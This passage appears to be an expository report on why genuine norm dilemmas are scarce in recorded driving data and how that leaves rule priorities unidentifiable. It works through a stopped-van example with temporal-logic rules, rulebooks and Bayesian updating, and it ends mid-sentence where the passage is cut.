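# The scarcity of genuine norm dilemmas in recorded human behavior

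## Rules, priorities and recorded driving

A norm is a requirement on behavior, such as "do not cross the solid line" or "leave room when you pass". People can usually keep their norms without having to think about how they rank. A norm dilemma arises when someone could keep either of two norms but not both. These dilemmas matter to researchers who want machines to learn norms by watching people, because a machine that has learned two rules must also learn which one takes priority. Much of their work concerns driving, where recordings are plentiful and the rules are unusually explicit. However, the recordings show ordinary driving, which seems to contain few dilemmas.

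Traffic law is written down, but it leaves a good deal out, which is a reason to infer rules from behavior as well. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe traffic rules as too fuzzy for a machine to use as they stand, and propose a legal study of the rules as part of formalizing them. Anyone who formalizes the rules also has to supply numbers. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns the UK Highway Code's advice on following distance into a check with an explicit threshold, and presents the equations as its own numerical reading of the Code. Local customs add to the written rules. *NuPlan* (2021), which announces a large collection of driving recordings, mentions that drivers in Pittsburgh have their own order of precedence for left turns.

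The case for learning norms by watching people is probably stronger outside traffic. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, point out that human norms form a large and inconsistent network, and that many of them hold only in some contexts. It is hard to see how anyone could write down such a network by hand.

The usual method for learning from observed behavior is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function, a numerical score under which the behavior would make sense. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) infer a logical formula instead, because people find reward functions hard to understand and correct, and because reward functions may be unable to express how some moral and social goals are structured in time. Their learner, the "apprentice", receives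 trajectories from a "demonstrator". A trajectory is the path an agent takes through a situation over time. The apprentice then searches for a short formula that the demonstrator's trajectories satisfy and random behavior does not. The comparison to random behavior is necessary because a formula that is always true fits any demonstrator perfectly.

### From a norm to a formula

The formulas belong to temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. Two of them do most of the work in driving. **G** ("globally") means that something holds at every moment, and **F** ("finally") means that it holds at some moment, now or later. A rule about the center line needs the first and a rule about getting somewhere needs the second:

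$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{the car is on its own side of the center line})$$

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,(\text{the car has reached the end of the block})$$

The first formula is false if the driver is on the wrong side of the road at any moment. The second is true if the driver reaches the end of the block within the next sixty seconds, the limit set by the subscript. Without that limit, a driver who sat still for an hour and then drove on would satisfy the rule. Time limits, and comparisons of measured quantities such as distance or speed, come from an extension called signal temporal logic. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses it for many of the 19 driving rules in its benchmark, including an "always" rule for the correct side of the road and an "eventually" rule for reaching the destination.

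Because a car may have to break a rule, each rule has a violation score that is zero when the trajectory keeps the rule and grows as the violation gets worse. If the score recorded only whether the rule was broken, a car that had slightly crossed a lane line would have no reason to avoid crossing further. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example, in which a car whose furthest reach into the next lane is one meter scores one meter against the rule of staying in lane.

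A score based only on how far a car leaves its lane can miss how long it stays out. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) consider two cars that swing equally far out of their lane around an obstacle. Only one comes back afterwards, but both get the same score because their greatest distance over the boundary is the same. Halder and colleagues fix this by also counting time outside the lane. The definition of crossing the boundary matters too. Chang and colleagues' standard version counts a car as on the wrong side if any part of its body is there. When they counted only the car's midpoint instead, the verdict changed on 69 of the trajectory pairs in their test data.

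*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) raises a more basic doubt, that temporal logic may be the wrong tool for real-life norms altogether. Temporal logic does seem to work for rules about lines, gaps and arrival times, but it is much less clear whether it would work as well for promises or politeness.

### A van in the lane

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in its lane on a two-way street with a solid center line. A driver coming up behind it has three rules to follow.

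- Clearance (C): always stay at least one meter from other vehicles.
- Line (L): never cross the center line.
- Progress (P): reach the end of the block within a minute.

The lane is too narrow to pass the van with a meter to spare. The van will stay for two minutes, nothing is coming the other way, and the line rule makes no exception for stopped vans. The driver can squeeze past inside the lane, cross the line, or wait. With some invented but reasonable numbers, the violation scores look like this:

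| What the driver does | C | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezes past, 40 cm from the van | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses the line | 0 | 1.2 m | 0 |
| Waits for the van to leave | 0 | 0 | 90 s |
| Drives the same street with no van | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every option in the first three rows breaks exactly one rule, so the scores alone do not determine what the driver should do. The driver also needs a priority order, a ranking that determines which rules to keep when not all of them can be kept. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) called a set of rules with such an order a "rulebook". They developed the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and wanted a specification precise enough for regulators to adopt. Their scheme gives an answer in every situation. Even if every outcome is bad, the car has to pick the least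 bad one.

To compare two trajectories, we look at the highest-priority rule each one breaks, and the better trajectory is the one whose rule ranks lower. With the rules ranked C, then L, then P, squeezing past breaks C, crossing the line breaks L, and waiting breaks only P, so waiting is best. If L and P trade places, crossing is best, and if C ranks last, squeezing past is best. If the highest-priority rule broken is the same for both trajectories, the one with the smaller score on that rule is better, so passing the van at 70 centimeters is better than passing it at 40. This is Xiao and colleagues' version. When the rules form a single ranked list, the original rulebook also compares lower rules if the higher ones tie. The comparison doesn't require anyone to decide how many seconds of delay a meter over the line is worth.

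The order need not rank every pair of rules. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as two rules that a rulebook might leave unranked. Censi and colleagues give an example much like the van's. A car meets an obstacle, and the rule against getting stuck outranks both lane keeping and clearance, which are not ranked against each other. Under that rulebook, any way past the obstacle is better than being stuck behind it, but squeezing past and leaving the lane cannot be compared. If the two rules are then ranked, the car squeezes past when lane keeping is higher and leaves the lane when clearance is.

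Halder and colleagues consider a case where a vehicle has broken down in the road. They rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in lane third. Of their five candidate trajectories, the best under this ranking drives around the vehicle and returns to its lane. If the last two rules were swapped, their scores would instead favor a trajectory that never leaves the lane and makes almost no progress. Changing only the order of the rules can therefore lead to nearly opposite behavior.

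When rules are ranked in a strict order, a slightly worse breach of a higher rule outweighs any improvement on lower ones, so a difference of a thousandth in the top rule's score can make every rule below it irrelevant. An alternative is to multiply each rule's score by a weight and add up the results. A large improvement on one rule can then make up for a small breach of another, but the right weights tend to change from one situation to the next.

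Somebody has to set the priorities among rules. In their work on norm conflicts, Kasenberg and Scheutz simply assigned them. Their simulated cleaning robot gives a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not talking while a person is speaking, 200 to avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 to not letting anyone get hurt. Few people would dispute this ranking, though it is hard to say why the third weight should be 200 and not 300. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulation set the priorities after public discussion, and they add that some could be learned from data. Ranking every rule individually quickly becomes unmanageable. Chang and colleagues count more than 10<sup>35</sup> possible orders for their 19 rules, so they rank groups of similar rules. If researchers could infer the order from how people already drive, they could avoid much of this work.

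### What the recordings contain

In research on learning from people, a demonstration is typically a sequence of situations and the action the demonstrator took in each. A driving log is the same kind of record, with far more detail and less control over what happens. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the nuPlan logs, which contain 1,282 hours of human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The operators had instructions to drive safely and in a natural style. According to the paper, human driving matters because many other datasets include automated driving, and a system that imitates those may pick up unwanted habits.

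Mixing human and automated driving in one dataset is a particular problem for anyone inferring norms, because some of the recorded behavior then reflects priorities that engineers set. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains such a mixture, in clips taken from the logs of the robotaxi company Waymo. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and includes video from eight cameras, the car's position, speed and acceleration, and an instruction that says only to go left, right or straight.

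Other logs contain more data. Each clip in the *nuReasoning* dataset (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also includes laser measurements of the surroundings, a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights, the planned route and a labeled box around each nearby road user. This is roughly enough to compute all three scores in the van example. The boxes give the gap to other vehicles, the map shows where the line is, and the route provides a way to measure progress.

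Huang and colleagues attach a written explanation to each of the driver's decisions, but a language model drafts it after seeing what the car went on to do, and human reviewers then check it. Huang and colleagues say that the result does not recover what the driver intended. Some planners instead treat the log itself as a norm. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) has a rulebook of 25 rules, two of which measure how closely the car follows the recorded trajectory. Such rules copy whatever priorities the driver had on that occasion without identifying them.

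Without the van, the driver stays in the lane, keeps a meter from everything and reaches the end of the block in half a minute, as the last row of the table shows. All three scores are zero, so that drive ranks first however the three rules are ordered. With the van there, the driver has to compromise on at least one rule, and an observer can learn something about the order from the choice. Most recordings contain no such conflict. Xu and colleagues, who could search logs covering millions of miles, found that the vast majority showed only routine driving.

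Kasenberg and Scheutz start from nearly the opposite premise, that norm conflicts are closer to the rule than the exception in everyday life. They give no count, and they are considering social life as a whole, so their premise need not contradict the driving logs. *NuPlan* says that Boston drivers "love to double park", and its logs carry automatic tags for double-parked vehicles. But these tags record only that a vehicle was there. Whether the driver behind it had to break a rule depends on lane width, oncoming traffic and how soon the vehicle moved.

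## What makes a conflict between rules genuine

To tell whether the driver behind a double-parked vehicle had to break a rule, we need to know which trajectories were available and which rules each one would have kept. A genuine conflict is a set of two or more rules that no available trajectory keeps together, although the driver could keep any smaller selection of them. In symbols, let $K(r)$ be the available trajectories on which rule $r$ has a violation score of zero. A set $S$ of two or more rules is in genuine conflict if

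$$\bigcap_{r \in S} K(r) = \varnothing \quad \text{but} \quad \bigcap_{r \in S'} K(r) \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every non-empty } S' \subsetneq S.$$

The condition on smaller sets excludes rules that are irrelevant to the conflict. Without it, we could add a rule about wearing a seat belt to any set of conflicting rules, and the larger set would still count as a conflict.

In the van example, waiting satisfies the clearance and line rules, squeezing past satisfies the line and progress rules, and crossing the line satisfies the clearance and progress rules. No option satisfies all three, so this is a three-way conflict, and no two of the rules conflict by themselves. The driver has to choose between clearance and progress only if crossing the line is already ruled out.

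Now suppose there is steady oncoming traffic, with no gap for the next two minutes. The driver can still squeeze past or wait, and both keep the line rule. Squeezing past breaks clearance and waiting breaks progress, so the conflict is now between those two rules. Pulling out into the traffic, even if physically possible, would not avoid the conflict, because the car would come within a meter of the oncoming vehicles and break clearance as well as the line rule. The driver's choice is therefore evidence only about how clearance ranks against progress.

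The conflict comes from the situation, not from a contradiction in the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reports the philosopher Ruth Marcus's proposal that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The driver's three rules probably pass that test, since a world without badly parked vans is easy to imagine, but they still conflict when the driver is stuck behind one.

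Philosophers often use the word "genuine" more strictly. In the encyclopedia's account, someone in a moral dilemma ought to do each of two or more things and can do each of them, but cannot do them all. This matches the definition above, but the account calls a dilemma genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's example of returning a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind fails this test, because preventing harm clearly matters more than returning the weapon. The stricter usage would exclude some of the best evidence for learning priorities. If almost everyone keeps the weapon, we learn how people rank the two norms. In this report, a conflict can therefore be genuine even when the right choice is obvious.

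### Suspending a norm at a cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm conflict as two things that are both obligatory but not possible together:

$$\text{Conflict}(\varphi, \psi) \leftrightarrow \mathbf{O}\varphi \wedge \mathbf{O}\psi \wedge \neg\Diamond(\varphi \wedge \psi)$$

Here **O** means "it is obligatory that" and the diamond means "it is possible that". This definition covers only pairs, so no two of the van driver's rules conflict under it when the road is clear. It also allows an obligation that nobody could meet, which would conflict with every other obligation.

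In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by having their simulated cleaning robot satisfy its norms as well as it can. At each time step, the robot chooses an action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, the check on that norm ignores that time step. Each suspension adds a penalty proportional to the norm's weight, and the penalty shrinks by 1 percent for each step into the future. The robot looks for the behavior with the lowest expected total penalty.

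The weights are again 1 for cleaning, 5 for interruptions, 200 for damage and 40,000 for injuries. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's second test, the robot faces a puddle that would damage it if vacuumed but evaporates in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 3, and the penalty for the damage from vacuuming would be 200, so the robot waits.

In the next example, the robot encounters broken glass, which injures anyone who walks into the room. A person next door changes rooms with a probability of one in eight at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125, or 5,001. The robot vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage. If it can also warn the person, who is probably on the phone, the interruption has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The total of 103.96 is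 still less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass.

That total depends heavily on the discount. If the discount were half a percent per step instead of 1 percent, the same arithmetic would give about 204, and the robot would damage itself to get the floor clean. If avoiding damage strictly outranked avoiding interruptions and cleaning, the robot would give the warning no matter how long the room stayed dirty. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

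The method also gives an answer when there is no genuine conflict. In the simplest test, the robot has only the cleaning norm, but a person keeps making messes and the battery keeps running down, so the robot sometimes suspends the norm to recharge. Even the puddle is a doubtful case of conflict, because the formula requires clean rooms at every moment and the puddle is there from the start. A norm to clean up each mess as soon as possible would conflict with avoiding damage.

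### Broken rules without a conflict

A driver who speeds on an empty road is just breaking a rule, because they could follow all the rules by driving more slowly. The rules genuinely conflict if they include a progress rule with a deadline that nobody could meet at the legal speed. But a driver presumably gains something from any breach, so we could always call that gain a norm afterwards and report a conflict. Anyone who searches recordings for conflicts should therefore settle the list of rules before looking at what the drivers did.

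*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) discusses the legal doctrine of necessity, which can justify breaking a law to prevent a greater harm, and gives the example of swerving into the wrong lane. If swerving prevents a crash, the rule against collisions conflicts with the rule about lanes. But if every available trajectory ends in a crash, the driver cannot keep the collision rule and can only affect how badly they break it.

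Whether a situation involves one rule or two can depend on how the rules are written. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as one moral precept that gives rise to two conflicting obligations. If the rule is "save your children", she cannot keep it, but there is no conflict between rules under the definition. If there is a separate rule for each child, the conflict is genuine. The same ambiguity arises when a car must hit one of two others, because a rulebook may contain one rule against all collisions or several rules for different kinds of road user. If there is only one rule, a priority order cannot settle the choice because there is no second rule to rank.

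### Exceptions and outranked rules

The van example assumed that the line rule makes no exception for stopped vans, but in the United Kingdom it does. According to *Lines and lane markings on the road*, which gives the text of the Highway Code, drivers may cross a solid white line on their side if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, if the road is clear. The British government's guide to *road markings* also makes an exception for a stationary vehicle blocking the way. A British driver behind the van could therefore cross the line on a clear road without breaking any rule, so the two rules would not conflict.

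However, the meaning of "if necessary" is arguable. The van will leave in two minutes, so the driver doesn't strictly need to pass it. To decide whether two minutes is too long to wait, we have to weigh progress against the purpose of the line, and the exception seemed to have settled much the same question already.

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, show what an exception does to a formula. In simplified form, they begin with a rule about red lights:

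$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{at a red light} \Rightarrow \text{stop before the line})$$

They then add an exception for ambulances and other priority vehicles:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{at a red light} \Rightarrow \text{stop before the line} \ \textbf{or} \ \text{cross it with a priority vehicle behind})$$

Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, another rule requires drivers to make way for ambulances, and the driver can only do so by crossing the line. Under the original red-light rule, this is a genuine conflict because the driver can't keep both rules. The amended rule permits crossing in this case, so there is no conflict, although nothing on the road has changed. A driver who stays put also keeps the amended rule, so the duty to make way still has to come from the other rule.

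The literature does not always distinguish exceptions from outranked rules. Manas and Paschke's definition of an exception includes cases where another rule overrides the first, and Manas and colleagues describe a higher-priority ethical rule as effectively creating an exception to a legal one. The two can lead to the same maneuver, but an outranked rule still applies and its violation score still counts. A driver who breaks the line rule to make progress should therefore go no further over the line than necessary, whereas an exception for stopped vans would make the score zero however far the car crossed. An observer might be able to distinguish them by how far drivers cross, although drivers have other reasons to stay near their own side.

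A similar difference applies to promises. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they let down. This makes sense if the duty to help outranked the promise, but less sense if the promise never covered emergencies.

One could try to write every priority into the rules as an exception. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute but contain tacit conditions that explain their apparent exceptions. This approach looks unworkable for traffic, where Halder and colleagues think that listing every combination of conflicting requirements in advance is cumbersome and often intractable.

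People also add exceptions to their rules later. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells an AI system not to share her medical records. After getting married, she allows it to tell her husband which prescriptions she takes, which adds an exception but leaves the rest of the ban in place. But if she first tells the system to share her health conditions with her children and later tells it not to share her medical records, the ban cancels the earlier instruction. If the order were unknown, both pairs of statements would look like conflicts.

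### Overlooked ways out

Some norms seem to conflict even though a person can follow both. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) gives the example of being told that you must cook on Monday and that you cannot cook vegetables in the morning. You can follow both norms by cooking something else, or by cooking the vegetables in the afternoon. Designers of multi-agent systems often handle such pairs by giving priority to the more specific norm, but Olson and colleagues prove that, in their system, the two norms do not conflict.

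In other cases the way out depends on the surroundings. Suppose a side street just before the van leads to the end of the block in 50 seconds. A driver who doesn't notice the side street will think the rules conflict, but the conflict is only apparent.

*Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018) describes a moral quasi-dilemma as a situation in which an agent knows of several courses of action that each violate some moral requirement, and does not immediately know of one that satisfies every requirement. In the main example, you are in the cockpit of a train that is approaching five railroad workers, and the brakes have failed. You have about ten seconds to decide whether to switch to another track, where there is one person. The situation resembles a standard trolley problem, except that the cockpit may be full of buttons and levers you haven't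 tried, and one of them might stop the train. The paper quotes the philosopher Philippa Foot, who thought it was up to the agent to "rack his brains for a way out" before declaring the conflict real.

A quasi-dilemma is defined by what the agent knows, but whether it is a genuine conflict or only an apparent one depends on what the agent can do. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that the only ways to find out for certain are to discover a solution or to rule out every possible plan. There are usually far too many plans to check, so it is much easier to show that a conflict is apparent than to show that it is genuine.

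An agent also has to stop searching at some point, and Kasenberg and colleagues think it should do so while there is still time to carry out the least bad option it has found. Thinking about more plans only takes time, but trying things out can make the situation worse. Pulling an unknown lever could do harm, for example, whereas shouting and waving at the workers is very unlikely to.

Agents' priorities are harder to infer when they don't know all their options or which rules apply. A driver who crosses the line without having noticed the side street is acting as if the conflict were genuine. That choice is probably as good a guide to the driver's priorities as it would be if the side street did not exist, yet an observer with a map would discard it. Conversely, a driver who never saw the solid line may be in a genuine conflict, but crossing the line is not evidence of how the driver ranks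 the rule against crossing it.

### Arriving too fast

Drivers can create their own conflicts. Suppose the van stands just past a bend and comes into view 35 meters ahead. With one second to react and hard braking at 7 meters per second squared, a car going 40 kilometers per hour stops in about 20 meters. A car going 60 needs more than 36, so it will hit the van unless the driver steers around it. Squeezing past breaks the clearance rule, crossing the line breaks the line rule, and braking in a straight line ends in a collision, which also breaks the clearance rule. The two rules therefore conflict, although the driver could have kept both by approaching more slowly.

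Automated planners can have the same problem. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck with a no-overtaking sign ahead. A planner that looks only a short way ahead does not detect the problem until it is too late to return to the right lane before the sign. If the planner reacts to the sign as soon as it is within sensor range, the car can move over in time.

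Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that someone caused their own dilemma, for instance by making two promises they knew they could not both keep. According to the encyclopedia, Donagan thought such dilemmas can exist without revealing any deep flaw in a moral theory, since the theory had already forbidden the conduct that led to them. Thomas Hill stressed that people should act rightly from each new moment on, whatever they did before. Hill's view seems more useful for inferring priorities. We can fix a moment, ask which trajectories were available from then on, and treat the choice between them as evidence. The driver's speed coming around the bend is a separate matter and may be a plain case of rule-breaking.

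### Conflicts that appear in hindsight

Suppose the driver expects the van to leave within ten seconds and waits, but the van stays for two minutes. In hindsight, the three rules conflicted and the driver gave up progress. But waiting seemed to keep every rule at the time, so the choice doesn't show that the driver ranks progress last.

A conflict can also be hidden in hindsight. Wongpiromsarn describes an automated car approaching a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk, 25 meters ahead. There is a 98 percent chance that they all stay off the road, and three other scenarios make up the remaining 2 percent. The score on the rule against hitting pedestrians depends on the speed at impact, so each trajectory has a range of possible scores across the four scenarios. The car also has rules about keeping its lane and not holding up traffic. In most recordings of such a scene, nobody would step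 out, and a car that drove straight on at normal speed would have kept all these rules. A driver who slowed down or moved over would still have been breaking one rule to reduce the risk of breaking another.

It therefore seems better to judge a conflict by what the driver could reasonably have expected. But a log contains only what happened, so researchers have to reconstruct the possible futures and their probabilities.

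### Trivial breaches

Suppose the lane is wide enough to pass the van with 98 centimeters to spare. Squeezing past then falls only 0.02 meters short of the required clearance, while waiting still counts as 90 seconds of delay. The conflict is as genuine as before because the shortfall is not zero. If clearance ranks first, the line rule second and progress last, the driver has to wait two minutes to avoid a two-centimeter shortfall.

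Most drivers would presumably pass. Read literally, that choice means they rank progress above clearance, and a machine that learned this ranking might also pass at 40 centimeters. The ranking is wrong because the drivers' choice depended on the size of the breach, which a strict ranking ignores.

Halder and colleagues address part of this problem by sorting violation scores into bands. Driving 0.5 kilometers per hour over the limit could count the same as driving 1 over, while driving 10 over would count as worse. When two trajectories fall into the same band on a higher rule, a lower rule can decide between them. But the lowest band contains only a score of zero, so even a tiny breach ranks below full compliance. In the van example, passing at 98 centimeters may count the same as passing at 95, but waiting still scores better on clearance.

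To remove the conflict altogether, we have to build a tolerance into the rule. Manas and colleagues mention one formalization of traffic law that lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 5 percent, in line with how the limit works in practice. The same tolerance on clearance would allow a gap of 95 centimeters or more, so the driver could pass the van without breaking a rule.

### The rules, the thresholds and the options

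Small changes to the van example can change the verdict, even if everyone agrees on where the van was and how long it stayed. Each row of this table shows the original case with one change.

| Change | What keeps every rule | Rules in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Clearance, line, progress |
| No progress rule | Waiting | None |
| Three minutes to reach the end of the block | Waiting | None |
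| Required clearance of 40 cm | Squeezing past | None |
| Exception for stopped vehicles | Crossing the line | None |
| Side street that takes 50 seconds | Going around | None |
| Steady oncoming traffic | Nothing | Clearance, progress |
| Driver arrives too fast to stop | Nothing | Clearance, line |

Whether a maneuver involves a conflict can depend on which rules a rulebook includes and where it sets their thresholds. In the 25-rule list from *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, a car breaks the main rule on vehicle collisions if it comes closer to another vehicle than half a meter times an adjustable factor. With the factor at 1, passing the van at 40 centimeters breaks the rule. At 0.75, the limit is 37.5 centimeters, and the same maneuver complies. The list also has a rule against "elephant racing", or driving side by side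 with another vehicle at a similar speed, which applies above 15 meters per second. A slow overtaking maneuver on a highway could involve a conflict under this list but not under a list without that rule.

The options are harder to specify than the rules because nobody can write out every trajectory a car might take. Halder and colleagues use their method when an ordinary planner has failed to find a trajectory that satisfies every requirement. They say there may be no such trajectory because other road users break the rules, the requirements are too restrictive, or some assumption is wrong. If a requirement is too restrictive, correcting it may make more sense than deciding what it outranks. A planner can also fail because it did not search widely enough, in which case the apparent conflict may be no more real than that of a driver who missed a side street.

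## Why behavior without conflicts leaves priorities open

On an empty street, the same drive is best under every priority order, so an observer who sees only drives like it can't tell a driver who puts clearance first from one who puts progress first. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A choice is evidence about a priority only if different orders predict different choices.
2. Where a driver can keep all the rules, every order predicts that the driver keeps them.
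3. Most recorded situations are of that kind.
4. So many different orders fit the record equally well.

### What one choice reveals

The first premise is a case of the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that an observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. If the ratio is 1, the observation supports neither hypothesis, and more observations of the same sort do not help because their ratios still multiply to 1. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, makes the same point about inverse reinforcement learning. If two reward functions lead to the same behavior, no method that uses only recordings of that behavior can tell them apart.

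Even a perfect fit to recorded behavior is therefore weak evidence that a reward function is the person's real one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial reward function that scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it in that situation. This function always reproduces the recorded behavior exactly, but it is not the person's real reward function, and the two can predict different behavior once the environment changes.

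*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why a reward function can remain unknown. The first is harmless because it concerns only the unit of reward, such as dollars or cents, which never affects what a person does. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions agree in the observed environment but would disagree in others. Uncertainty about a strict priority order is entirely of the second kind, because these orders have no units and we can imagine a situation where any two of them disagree. Observing behavior in new situations can resolve it. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose the environments needs only a small number of them, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that two suitably different environments are typically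 enough to identify a reward function. For a priority order, environments are suitably different only if the rules conflict in at least one of them.

Linguists have worked out exactly what we can infer about a strict ranking from one choice. In Optimality Theory, a grammar is a ranked list of constraints, and the correct form of a word is the one that does best under the ranking, even if it breaks some constraints. Prince shows in *The pursuit of theory* that when one option beats another, some constraint that favors the winner must outrank every constraint that favors the loser. We learn nothing from that choice about where to rank constraints on which the two options score equally.

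This condition also explains the second premise. When a trajectory follows every rule, no rule favors an alternative. No rule needs to be outranked, so every priority order satisfies the condition.

A choice can also rule out some orders without ranking any particular pair of rules. Suppose the stopped vehicle is a truck so wide that a driver can pass it only by both crossing the line and coming within a meter of it. If the driver waits, that breaks only the progress rule, so either clearance or the line rule must outrank progress, but the choice doesn't show which. Four of the six possible orders remain. At the original van, one of them would have the driver cross the line, two wait, and one squeeze past, so the observer still can't rule out any of the three actions. *The Irreducible Uncertainty of Ranking and Ordering* (2021) describes the same pattern in grammars and points out that no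 partial order can express "A or B outranks C". A rulebook with a partial order therefore can't record what the observer learned from the truck.

The observer also needs the right list of rules. Suppose a driver who never passes stopped vehicles near children waits behind the van because a school is letting out. An observer who knows only about clearance, the line and progress would conclude that progress ranks last, when the driver might well rank it above the line rule. Prince warns that omitting a constraint that favors the chosen option can produce a false ranking that more data may not correct. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes a similar problem with reward functions, which can absorb the effects of beliefs and constraints that a model omits.

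### Six orders for the van

The norms of clearance (C), line (L) and progress (P) can be ranked in six strict orders. A clip without the van is equally likely under all six. An observer who starts by giving each order a probability of 1/6 will still give each 1/6 after a million such clips.

Now the driver meets the van on a clear road and crosses the line. Crossing leaves more clearance than squeezing past and makes more progress than waiting, but unlike either of them, it breaks the line rule. The driver must therefore rank the line rule last, but either clearance or progress could rank first. Watching the driver make the same choice again won't settle which. To find out, the observer needs a conflict in which crossing is not an option, such as meeting the van with steady oncoming traffic.

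Real drivers are less consistent than this. Suppose the driver takes the best option under their own order with a probability of 0.9, and each of the other two with a probability of 0.05. A crossing then has a probability of 0.9 under the two orders with the line rule last and 0.05 under the other four. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of C, P, L is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{6} \times 0.9}{\frac{1}{6} \times (2 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.05)} = \frac{0.9}{2} = 0.45.$$

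The order P, C, L also rises to 0.45, and each of the other four falls to 0.025. If the driver crosses again at a second van, the two leading orders rise to about 0.497 each. Further crossings bring both closer to 0.5, but the two stay equal.

The driver then comes up behind a van while there is steady oncoming traffic. The only reasonable options are to squeeze past or wait, and the driver waits. Suppose that, with two options, the driver takes the better one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The table shows the probability of each order after one crossing and after the wait that follows.

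| Order, highest first | Best option on a clear road | At the start | After one crossing | After waiting in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, P, L | Cross the line | 0.167 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| P, C, L | Cross the line | 0.167 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| C, L, P | Wait | 0.167 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| L, C, P | Wait | 0.167 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| L, P, C | Squeeze past | 0.167 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| P, L, C | Squeeze past | 0.167 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

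The million clips without a van gave no evidence about which order the driver follows, but two well-chosen conflicts are enough to make one order clearly the most likely, even if the driver is fairly unreliable.

An observer doesn't always need to know the full order of an agent's priorities to predict something about its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how far an agent's past behavior determines its choices in a new environment. It calls an agent "weakly predictable" if an observer can rule out at least one of its options. If a driver never errs, an observer who has seen one crossing can rule out both squeezing past and waiting when the driver next meets a van on a clear road. In steady oncoming traffic, the observer can rule out neither.

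Bellot and colleagues give a medical example of the second situation. An AI system has exact information about how well each of two treatments works in its current patients, whose disease also depends on blood pressure. Doctors then want to use the system for patients taking another drug that holds blood pressure at a set level. Two internal models of the disease can match everything observed so far and still predict that different treatments will work better for the new patients.

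Tesar and Smolensky (2000) note that *N* ranked constraints in a grammar allow *N*! orders. By the same formula, three rules have 6 possible orders and 14 rules have about 87 billion. A learner doesn't have to eliminate these orders one at a time. Swapping two rules that are neighbors in the ranking changes the outcome only when a choice comes down to those two, so the learner must see at least one such choice for each pair of neighbors. For 14 rules, that makes 13 comparisons, but the learner doesn't know in advance which rules are neighbors and so which comparisons it needs.

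### How a large record can miss a conflict

The third premise, that conflicts are uncommon, is an empirical one, and Kasenberg and Scheutz would dispute it for social life in general. But some invented rates show how much depends on it. Suppose that a particular conflict, such as the van with oncoming traffic, arises once in 100,000 clips. If clips are independent, the probability that a set of 10,000 contains no example is

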